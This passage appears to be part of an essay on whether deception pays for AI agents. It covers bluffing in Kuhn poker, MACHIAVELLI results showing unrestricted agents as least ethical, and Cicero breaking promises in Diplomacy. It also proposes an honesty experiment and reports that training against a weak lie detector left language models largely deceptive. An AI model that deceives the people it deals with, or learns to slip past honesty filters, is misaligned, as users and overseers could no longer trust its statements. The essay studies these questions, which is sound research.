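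The claim that deception helps has better support. Without bluffing, the second player in Kuhn's game goes from winning to losing, and DeepMind's Conditional Deviator won far more often than the honest negotiators. Park and colleagues cite MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based stories in which an AI can pursue its goals through ethical or unethical actions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restrictions were the most successful and the least ethical, and GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between success and ethical behavior.

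An agent loses less by being honest where other players can respond to deception. Against opponents who punished betrayal, even the carefully tuned Learned Deviator won only slightly more often than they did. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), the university's account of Wongkamjan and colleagues' study of Cicero, reports that the program's messages often lacked coherence and did not reflect what it intended to do. If Cicero won mainly through its moves, more honest messages might have hurt its results very little.

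Soares would not find this reassuring, because deception may become harder to prevent without hurting performance as AIs grow more capable. Training an AI to avoid obvious deception hardly interferes with its tasks, so early attempts may go well. Stopping a more capable AI from combining useful methods in new ways would interfere with everything it does. On this view, an easy success with a program like Cicero is weak evidence about later systems.

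Researchers could use Cicero to measure how much an agent loses by being honest in Diplomacy. They could increase the small bonus that its planner gave to orders that fitted the conversation, so that Cicero would break a promise only for a larger gain. But the bonus also pulls Cicero towards customary human moves, so changing it would affect more than honesty. A cleaner experiment would penalise only orders that depart from a promise when Cicero has not warned the other player.

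The two versions would then play against people. The researchers would compare their scores and use the logs to determine whether each broken promise was false when made or the agent changed its plan later. Half of the games should be between strangers, as in the online league, and half between people who meet repeatedly. The honest version might do worse among strangers but better among people who remember how it treated them.

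How developers impose honesty also matters. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (2025), Chris Cundy of the research organisation FAR.AI reports that training against an accurate lie detector made language models overwhelmingly honest, but training against a poor one left more than 80% of their responses deceptive. Cicero's developers used their imperfect filter only to discard messages. If they had also trained the language model to get messages past it, the model might have learned to write the contradictions that the filter missed.
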